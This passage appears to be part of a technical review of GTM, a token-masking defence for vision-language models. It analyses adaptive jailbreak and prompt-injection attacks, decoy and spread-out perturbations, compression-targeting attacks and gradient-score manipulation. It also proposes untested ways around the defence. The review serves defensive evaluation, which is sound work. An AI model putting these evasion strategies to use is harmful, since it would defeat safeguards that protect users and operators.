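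That correction makes GTM look better, but the same weakness probably affects the numerator too. If the optimiser couldn't make good use of the larger bound against an undefended model, it is unlikely to have found the best images against GTM, which is a harder problem. The two errors bias the ratio in opposite directions, so the absolute rates are more informative. By those rates, an informed attacker can break at least about a fifth of the requests at the smaller bound and a third at the larger one.

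A 32% success rate is still quite useful to a jailbreaker, who can make several images and try them all in private. Three such images would together succeed on 68% of requests if their successes were independent, which matches the undefended rate. The successes of real images would overlap more than independent ones would, and Zhang and colleagues could measure how much by optimising the same attack from several starting points.

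In the static jailbreak tests, GTM had the lowest attack success rate of the five defences at both bounds. Under the second adaptive strategy, its rates were about the same as the static rates for ASTRA (15.45% and 31.81%), a defence that steers the model's internal state away from harmful answers. This doesn't make ASTRA as good as GTM, since an attack designed for ASTRA would presumably succeed more often too, but we can't use the static results to rank the defences against informed attackers.

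### What the attacks left out

One thousand steps may not have been enough for the two strategies that worked. The soft mask got 10,000 steps and made no progress. Without a curve of success against steps, we can't tell whether the two strategies' success rates had levelled off. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention restarting from different starting points or saving the best image found during the attack.

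An attacker could also combine the two working strategies by calculating L_CE after masking, as in the second, and adding a penalty on the scores, as in the first. The penalty would discourage reliance on the top tokens, while the masked loss would measure how well the attack works without them.

The universal image was also tested on requests that were not used to optimise it. Because GTM's mask depends on the prompt, the image had to work under the masks for those new requests. A jailbreaker normally knows their own request, so they can optimise the image for that request alone and compute the exact mask at every step. That should be considerably easier, and it is what many jailbreakers would do. The universal test is closer to someone sharing an image for others to use.

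Neither adaptive strategy was tested against GTM without a perturbation bound, the case that Bailey and colleagues consider most relevant to jailbreaks. Static images with no bound succeeded 97.27% of the time on the undefended model and 0.91% of the time under GTM. Both adaptive strategies succeeded more often when the bound doubled, so their success rate without a bound could be well above 32%. Testing this would also help show whether the optimiser is strong enough.

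Some static attacks already come close to these rates by exploiting the text. GTM let through about a quarter of the token-aligned attacks and about a quarter of the UMK attacks. The second strategy succeeded only 19% of the time at the smaller bound, although the attacks differ too much for a strict comparison. An informed attacker could start with one of these static attacks and run GTM inside the optimisation, but Zhang and colleagues adapted only the plain image attack.

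Zhang and colleagues also do not report a test with a fixed mask, which would help explain the remaining protection. If blanking the same 5% of tokens at every step brought attack success at the larger bound back to around 68% or more, the changing mask would be the obstacle, and better optimisation might overcome it.

The adaptive tests also don't cover prompt injection or adversarial patches, and GTM might do better against these. An injection often needs an exact command, and the attacker can't know the user's prompt. An adversarial patch has few visual tokens to work with. In LLaVA-1.5, an 84-pixel square can cover as few as 36 image patches, and GTM removes 29 tokens. If GTM's scores correctly identified the attacked area, only about seven tokens would remain there, plus whatever influence the encoder had spread elsewhere. But the scores might not identify that area once the attacker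 is working against them.

The jailbreak example that Zhang and colleagues print comes from Qwen2-VL, and they describe no adaptive attack on Phi-3-Vision or LLaVA-1.5. GTM's static results were similar across all three models, but it might resist adaptive attacks better or worse on the other two, because an adaptive attack depends on how each model's scores respond to changes in the pixels.

### What the paper tells its readers

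The first version of the paper contained no adaptive attacks, and its conclusion left them to future work. Zhang and colleagues later added the three strategies and the UltraBreak and JPS tests, but the conclusion still lists adaptive attackers as future work. A reader who skips the appendices would not learn that anyone had tried to get around GTM.

On the ICML page, Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that GTM reduces attack success rates "to near zero", and they repeat the claim in the lay summary, without limiting it in either place to attackers who don't know about the defence. The claim is accurate for most of their static image attacks, but their own adaptive tests contradict it for informed attackers. A better summary of the same experiments would be "near zero against most static image attacks, and up to about a third against our adaptive ones".

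GTM's developers deserve credit for running these attacks and publishing the unflattering results, which the main papers on most of the related defences don't do. They have also released GTM's code, so other researchers can attack the defence without rebuilding it.

### Evidence from other teams

Nobody outside the team appears to have published an attack on GTM, a replication of its results or a review. All the evidence on how GTM handles adaptive attacks therefore comes from its inventors, who had less reason than a rival to keep improving an attack once it had partly worked. Work on other ways of removing visual tokens gives some idea of what an outside test might find.

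The closest parallel is an adaptive test of OOD-VTP, which drops the visual tokens that the text attends to least. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the full pruning rule and optimises the image through it. On AdvBench, this attack succeeded 12%, 18%, 18% and 32% of the time at four attack budgets, compared with up to 66% on the undefended model. The percentages suggest about 50 test cases. If so, the 32% is compatible with a true rate from 21% to 46%.

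GTM and OOD-VTP choose tokens by nearly opposite rules, but the highest adaptive success rate was about 32% against each. That is roughly half the highest undefended rate in the OOD-VTP test and half the undefended rate at the larger bound in the GTM test. The match is partly a coincidence, since the tests used different models and settings, but it suggests that GTM's losses don't come only from something peculiar to its score. Gu and colleagues say that the adaptive attack beat the static one at larger budgets, which implies that it had no advantage at smaller ones. If it did worse there, the cause was probably its optimiser, because an informed attacker can always submit the static image.

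*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that discard visual tokens to save computing time. Existing attacks optimise an image using all the tokens, but the model answers from only a subset. The paper argues that this mismatch makes such models look more robust than they are, and introduces an attack called CAGE to correct for it. GTM's static tests have the same mismatch, which may explain much of the fall to near zero.

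CAGE is meant to work when the attacker doesn't know which compression method the model uses or how many tokens it will keep. That could help a third-party attacker who can't compute GTM's mask because they don't have the user's prompt. But CAGE might not work on GTM without changes. Compression methods that save computing time usually keep the most important tokens, while GTM removes the ones with the most influence on the hidden state. An adversarial image that relies on important tokens surviving could therefore fail badly against GTM.

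The closest thing to an outside comparison with GTM is in *AVERT* (2026), which proposes a competing defence against prompt injection. AVERT assumes that an injected answer depends on a few directions in the values of the image tokens, whereas GTM assumes that it depends on a few tokens. AVERT estimates these directions by comparing each picture with statistics from clean ones. It then tests whether the model's answer looks injected, partly by checking whether the answer is unrelated to the user's question. If the answer looks injected, AVERT removes the suspicious directions and repairs the answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer.

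*AVERT* reports a better combined score for protection and usefulness than "image-token masking" across four models and four sets of injection attacks, but its conclusion does not name the masking method. Even if that method is GTM, AVERT could have scored higher by doing less damage to ordinary answers rather than by stopping more attacks. AVERT leaves unflagged answers alone, while GTM masks 5% of the tokens in every picture. The comparison would be evidence about GTM's resistance to informed attackers only if the attacks had been optimised with the masking in place.

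## Whether an attacker can steer which tokens are removed

When Zhang and colleagues attacked GTM with full knowledge of it, up to about a third of their attempts succeeded. That rate doesn't show how the attacks succeeded. The images may have spread the attack over so many tokens that masking 5% of them had little effect, or they may have distorted the scores so that GTM masked the wrong tokens. A better scoring method would help against distorted scores, but not against an attack that still works after its highest-scoring tokens are masked.

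### Moving the attack and moving the mask

In a simple example, a picture has 20 tokens and a defence masks the token with the highest score. Each token adds up to 3 units of push towards the attacker's output, and the attack succeeds if at least 10 units remain after masking. A token's score equals its push unless the attacker interferes.

An attacker who doesn't know about the mask might stop at 3, 3, 3 and 1 on four of the 20 tokens, which add up to exactly 10. The defence removes one of the 3s, leaving 7, so the attack fails. Anyone who studied this image would conclude that the attack depends on those four tokens. But an attacker who knows about the mask can put 0.6 on all 20 tokens, for a total of 12. The defence removes 0.6, and the remaining 11.4 is enough.

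Spreading the attack across tokens cannot work if only four tokens can influence the output. The attacker can reach at most 12, and the mask removes 3, leaving 9, which is too little however long the optimiser runs. A fifth usable token would make spreading the attack possible.

| Attack | Push before masking | Token removed | Push left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the mask: 3, 3, 3, 1 | 10 | A token with push 3 | 7 | Fails |
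| 0.6 on each of 20 tokens | 12 | Any token | 11.4 | Succeeds |
| Only four usable tokens, 3 on each | 12 | A token with push 3 | 9 | Fails |
| Only five usable tokens, 3 on each | 15 | A token with push 3 | 12 | Succeeds |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 and a decoy | 10 | The decoy | 10 | Succeeds |

In general, if the attacker can use n tokens with a limit of c on each, the defence masks k of them and the attack needs a total of T, then the attack can succeed when

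(n − k) · c ≥ T.

In the sliding-window experiment, Zhang and colleagues found how many tokens a finished attack used. They didn't measure n, the number of tokens an attacker could use, which the mask's security depends on.

The last row of the table shows the other strategy. The attacker keeps the original 3, 3, 3 and 1, but gives a fifth token a high score and no push. The defence masks this decoy and leaves the attack intact. GTM always masks the same share of tokens, so on LLaVA-1.5 each decoy would use up one of the 29 places for masked tokens. Real tokens interact, so their effects don't just add up, which could help either the attacker or the defence.

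### Whether attacks have to be sparse

Zhang and colleagues unintentionally give a reason to think that n is large. GTM lowered accuracy on HR-Bench-4K by about as many points as it lowered the score on MM-Vet, even though an answer on HR-Bench-4K can depend on a tiny object. They suggest that the model spreads information about even a small object over several tokens, whereas an attack concentrates on a few. If so, the model can evidently use a signal that is spread out, and an attacker could try to make one.

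*Sparse Tokens Suffice* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that concentration depends on how the attacker optimises. It examines jailbreaks hidden in sound recordings, which audio language models also convert into tokens. On Qwen3-Omni, the recordings averaged 60 tokens, and the top 16% of the tokens held 90% of the gradient energy, the sum of the squared slopes. Squaring makes the concentration look stronger than it is. If two tokens have slopes of 3 and eight have slopes of 1, the first two hold 69% of the energy but only 43% of the total slope.

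Fang and colleagues then restricted the attack, at each step, to the parts of the recording that belonged to a quarter of the tokens. It succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 87% when it could change the whole recording. This shows that an attack can work through a few tokens but not that it has to, so it supports GTM's premise less than it first appears to.

Another of their results points the other way. When they optimised an attack over the whole recording and then pruned the finished changes, it consistently failed. Although the gradients were concentrated, the attack evidently needed some of the changes that pruning removed. An attack optimised under a restriction could work without those changes because the optimiser had never been able to rely on them. Optimising through a mask might similarly make an image attack work without its top tokens, although changing part of a recording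 isn't the same as deleting a token after the encoder has processed it.

Text jailbreaks look less sparse, since *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) found that about 83% of the tokens in optimised suffixes had a high impact.

*AVERT* describes how an attack on an image might spread across its tokens. Inside the language model, text tokens receive image information as a weighted average of vectors called values, one per image token, so a change shared by all the values reaches the text whichever image tokens the text attends to. To look for such a change, the researchers compared attacked images with the clean originals, averaged the difference over all image tokens and removed that one direction from every token in every layer. This stopped 90% of the successful VMA-style attacks and 54% of the ImgHijack-style ones, while removing a random direction stopped 8%.

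GTM would be a poor defence if every token carried the same harmful shift, because the 95% of tokens it leaves in place would still carry that shift. The average shift doesn't measure how evenly the tokens share it. If one token out of 576 moves by 576 units, the average is the same as if all of them move by one unit, and removing the direction of the shift would stop the attack in both cases.

*AVERT*'s comparison of defences suggests that the sharing wasn't even. The researchers ran GTM's published code on four models, masking 5% of the image tokens, and it removed nearly every injection. This is an outside replication of GTM's results against attackers who don't know about the defence. It suggests that these injections relied heavily on a few tokens even though they also pushed in a common direction. (It is also possible that losing almost any 5% of the tokens would have broken them.)

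Repeating the sliding-window experiment on the images that got past GTM would help settle the question. If those images no longer had a few positions where masking sharply reduced attack success, the sparsity would have come from the attacks, not the model. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test, though it would need only images they already have.

### Attacks on models that drop tokens to save time

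Attackers can already steer token selection in a related setting, visual token compression. Compression methods save computation by ranking visual tokens, usually by how much attention they receive, and keeping only the highest-ranked ones, but this ranking is fragile.

In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from GTM's, first added random noise to pictures from POPE, a set of questions about which objects a picture contains, and tested LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL on them. The fewer tokens the models kept, the more the noise reduced accuracy. The team then gave the models the noisy pictures but made them keep the tokens that ranked highest in the clean ones, and accuracy returned almost to the clean level. The noise had left the content of the tokens mostly usable and had lowered accuracy by changing which ones were kept.

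Their compression-aware attack, CAA, is designed to do this. It changes only the areas that originally ranked low, pushes their tokens up the ranking so that useful ones drop out, and corrupts the content of the tokens that survive. The extra harm an attack does when compression is on averaged 47.61% for CAA and 2.36% for earlier attacks. A second version, for attackers who can't see the target model, adds a border to the picture and makes the model keep border tokens that contain nothing useful, much like the decoy in the 20-token example.

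CAGE concentrates its changes on the tokens most likely to survive pruning. Gu and colleagues, who argue that pruning can improve safety, report that their own pruning rule withstood CAGE, so an attack designed for one selection method may not work on another.

Two papers from September 2026 describe attacks that leave the uncompressed model almost unharmed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, introduced CIRA, which needs the weights of the image encoder but not the language model, the user's question or the compression method. The attack has two goals:

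1. Reverse the order of the encoder's token priorities, so that the tokens that mattered most in the clean picture fall to the bottom.
2. Keep the content of the displaced tokens close to what it was, so that a model with access to every token still answers correctly.

Li and colleagues made one altered version of each image and tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with four compression methods and four token budgets. On average, the attack made the model fail only under compression on 20.35% of the questions it had previously answered correctly both with and without compression. Without compression, the attacked model failed on 6.92% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Failures became more common as compression increased. With one method on POPE, the failure rate rose from 7.61% when the model kept 192 tokens to 26.96% when it kept 32.

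Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, used a simpler objective. Their attack, FATA, picks the 64 tokens that receive the most attention in the clean picture. It then minimises

attention to those tokens + λ · (1 − average cosine similarity to their original content).

The first term makes the tokens look unimportant, and the second protects what they contain. Yan and colleagues compared FATA with CAA, CAGE and a version of their own attack that used only the first term, with pixel changes of at most 2/255. The right-hand column counts only cases where the model would have answered correctly without compression and compression did not harm the clean picture.

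| Attack | Accuracy kept without compression | Cases that fail once compression is on |
|---|---|---|
| FATA | 96.3% | 22.1% |
| First term of FATA only | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| CAA | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| CAGE | 36.6% | 43.1% |

CAGE does the most damage, but it also breaks the full model. Lowering attention alone also spoils the tokens' content, as the second row shows, so it is hard to change a token's rank while preserving what it does. FATA's second term solves much of this problem. These compressed results come from a controlled set-up in which the researchers filled all 576 positions with copies of the surviving tokens. Not every deployed system does this.

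CAA does much worse in these comparisons than in its inventors' tests. When Li and colleagues tried it on two of their compression methods, it caused compression-only failures in 2% to 4% of cases on average. CAA was designed for a known compression rule that uses the user's text, but the later papers tested it on several other rules. That probably explains much of the difference, although the papers also measure failure differently.

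Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of tokens was causing failures. They took images that failed only under compression, left the encoder's output unchanged and exchanged 7.5% of the surviving tokens for dropped ones. Random exchanges corrected 17.4% of the failures, while exchanges chosen using the right answer corrected 42.0%. The answers therefore depended on which tokens the model kept, not only on how many.

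*Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) proposes SAP, a defence for models that prune tokens, and argues that adaptive attacks on it would take a lot of computation because there are more than 100 pruning methods and an attacker would have to optimise against every combination. The paper doesn't test this claim. CIRA's results count against it, since each of its images worked to some extent across four pruning methods and four budgets that the attack used no information about. But Li and colleagues don't report a test of CIRA against SAP.

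### How much of this applies to GTM

Compression drops the lowest-ranked tokens, so an attacker who wants it to fail has to make useful tokens look unimportant. GTM removes the highest-ranked tokens instead, so an attacker facing it wants harmful tokens to look unimportant so that the model keeps them. Both attackers need to lower a token's score without destroying its content. FATA does this for 64 tokens at once, while GTM masks only 29 in LLaVA-1.5.

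The two settings differ in other ways that probably make GTM harder to deceive. CIRA and FATA manipulate attention inside the image encoder, but the language model uses the tokens to answer the question. The attacker can exploit the mismatch between the network that scores the tokens and the one that answers. GTM takes its scores from the same language model that writes the answer, so a token's score is more likely to track its real influence.

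The attackers' goals also differ, because any wrong answer counts as a success for a compression attack, as it did in most of the attacks on classifiers. Most of the failures occurred when the model had lost most of its image tokens. Keeping 192 of 576 tokens drops two-thirds of them, and keeping 32 drops 94%, so we can't use these failure rates to estimate how often an attack would get past a defence that drops 5%.

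Zhang and colleagues attacked GTM using a penalty on high scores, which has roughly the same structure as FATA, and reached 26% success at the larger perturbation bound. This is some direct evidence that the approach works on GTM, though nobody has shown whether it worked by spreading the attack, hiding the important tokens, or both.

The compression attacks CIRA and FATA produce images that leave the full model's answers mostly correct and cause failures only after some tokens are removed. An attacker might similarly make an image that is harmless until GTM masks it, a possibility that the tests of GTM haven't explored. GTM computes its scores on the complete image, when there would be no working attack to locate. The masking-at-every-step attack could have produced such images by accident, because it measured success only after masking. Running those images on the undefended model would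 show whether it did.

GTM masks a fixed share of tokens. If a defender instead made the number depend on the scores, with a rule such as "mask every token that scores above 5", an attacker could also try to lower all the scores so that nothing is masked. *MOAT* (2026) describes two attacks that exploit a similar weakness in image classifiers that decide for each picture how many tokens to keep. DeSparsify alters a single picture, while SlowFormer uses one patch for a whole dataset. Both make the classifier keep more tokens and so use more computation.

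### Manipulating saliency maps

Research on explanations for image classifiers raises the same doubt about gradient scores. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), altered pictures slightly so that the classifier gave the same label but its saliency map highlighted different areas. Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), made the map resemble an image they chose while the classifier's output hardly changed.

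Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. A simple function shows the effect:

f(x) = 0.01 · sin(100x).

The function 0.01 sin(100x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope varies between −1 and 1. Raising x from 0 to about 0.016 changes the value by only 0.01 but lowers the slope from 1 to 0. If a network's output curves this sharply, a tiny change to a picture can greatly alter the gradients without changing the answer. GTM's score is also a gradient, so it could have the same weakness.

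These two attacks kept the classifier's output the same, but an attacker targeting GTM must change the output and distort the score at the same time. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2019), by Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, is therefore a closer parallel. They trained patches that changed the classifier's label without standing out on the map from Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method. This is still far from showing that the same approach would work on a language model's hidden state, and none of the three papers tested a defence that masks tokens.

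Averaging can make a score harder to manipulate. GTM could compute its score on several slightly shifted or noisy copies of a picture and mask the tokens that score highly on average, though this would require more forward and backward passes. Li and colleagues tried a similar defence, which stabilises the selection across shifted views. It greatly reduced the effect of CIRA, but a version of CIRA adapted to the defence regained part of its effectiveness.

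### Gradient Cuff

There is also some evidence that a gradient-based score can resist an informed attacker. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) introduced a jailbreak detector for text models. It builds on the observation that a model will sometimes refuse a harmful request and sometimes answer it, because its replies are generated with some randomness. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss as 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model refuses, and find that it tends to change more steeply around harmful requests than around ordinary ones.

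For each request, the detector does the following:

1. Draw ten replies and reject the request if the model refuses in more than half of them.
2. Otherwise, move the request's embedding slightly in ten random directions and draw ten more replies for each.
3. Estimate the gradient of the refusal loss from the changes in the refusal rate.
4. Reject the request if the length of this gradient is above a threshold.

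This takes up to 110 replies. The threshold comes from ordinary requests, with the aim of rejecting no more than 5% of them.

Hu and colleagues adapted the GCG, PAIR and TAP attacks to the detector. PAIR and TAP have a language model rewrite the request in response to feedback. The table gives the share of jailbreaks the defended model refused, so higher is better for the defender.

| Model | Attack | Refused, ordinary attack | Refused, adapted attack |
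|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | PAIR | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | TAP | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Adapting the attack made little difference in five of the six cases. Most defences have done worse against adapted attacks, and this result shows that a gradient score isn't necessarily easy to beat, even for an attacker who knows about it.

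The exception is Vicuna, where adapted PAIR nearly halved the refusal rate, to 35.6%. Across the six kinds of ordinary jailbreak in the main tests, the first step alone refused 29.6% of requests on that model, and the full detector refused 74.3%. The rate under adapted PAIR is much closer to that of the first step alone, so the gradient check may have contributed very little there. This comparison is rough because the main-test rates average over several attacks.

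The GCG results are weaker evidence than they appear, because gradient attacks on text are unreliable even without a defence. An attacker on Gradient Cuff must also work against a score that the defender estimates from random replies, whereas a GTM attacker can compute the exact score and alter pixels smoothly. Gradient Cuff is also a detector, so its results, like those for AmI and JBShield, only roughly indicate how well GTM would resist attack.

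### When an attacker breaks the theorem's assumptions

An attacker can get past GTM even if the ranking theorem holds and the scores rank the tokens correctly. In the 20-token example, the attacker who spreads 0.6 over every token leaves all the scores correct, and the attack survives because the top token contributes little to it.

Correct gradients can also give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a whole token. Suppose one token's push levels off as its strength x grows, following 3 · (1 − e⁻ˣ). At x = 5 the push is 2.98, but the slope is only 0.02. Another token has a push of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5. A gradient score ranks the second token about 25 times higher, even though removing the first would weaken the attack about six times as much. An attacker who drives the important tokens into the flat part of the curve could hide them from the gradient score while every gradient remains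 correct.

The ranking itself can go wrong if the assumptions fail. The most exposed assumption is that g, the direction in which the hidden state h₁ has to move to affect the later output tokens, lines up with h₁. Suppose instead that g = λh₁ + r, where r is perpendicular to h₁. If Jⱼ stands for the effect of token j on the hidden state, the later part of the loss gradient is

g · Jⱼ = λ(h₁ · Jⱼ) + r · Jⱼ.

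GTM's score captures the first term but not the second. The theorem's small error term doesn't cover r · Jⱼ, which can be large for some tokens and zero for others.

A small misalignment between g and h₁ can change the tokens' order of importance. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, GTM masks B, which is the right choice when g points along h₁. If g turns a little over 22 degrees towards the perpendicular direction, C becomes more important than B, even though the cosine similarity between g and h₁ is still about 0.93. C has such a large effect on the hidden state in the perpendicular direction that even a small r makes it matter.

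An attack that runs GTM at every step favours images whose harmful effect survives the mask, including those whose important tokens have low scores. The attacker therefore needn't aim for low scores on those tokens.

The theorem also assumes that the attack moves the visual tokens only slightly. Li and colleagues measured how far tokens moved in images made with VEAttack, which is designed to disrupt the encoder. They took the tokens that compression had removed and divided them into three groups by how much their direction had changed. The average cosine similarity to the clean version was about 0.37 in the group that moved least and 0.10 in the group that moved most, where the altered vectors were almost perpendicular to the originals. Changes this large could easily make the theorem's "small" error exceed the differences between the scores. VEAttack is an extreme case, and an attack on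 GTM may need much smaller changes.

Breaking one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't always help the attacker. The theorem assumes token alignment, which an attacker can break by forcing a different first token, but this makes the attack easier to detect. In the controlled test, GTM stopped nearly all of the unaligned attacks but let through about a quarter of the aligned ones.

The theorem also assumes that the attack works on the full image, before any masking. It does not cover an image that becomes harmful only after GTM removes some tokens, because the theorem's scores and loss gradient both describe the unmasked image, on which the attack fails.

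Zhang and colleagues could find out which of these happened in their own adaptive attacks by taking each image that got through, removing its tokens one at a time, and comparing each token's score with how much removing it weakens the attack. If the scores still matched the damage, the attack had spread out, and masking more tokens might help, though it would make ordinary answers somewhat worse. If the most damaging removals had low scores, the attacker had distorted the ranking, and GTM would need a different score.
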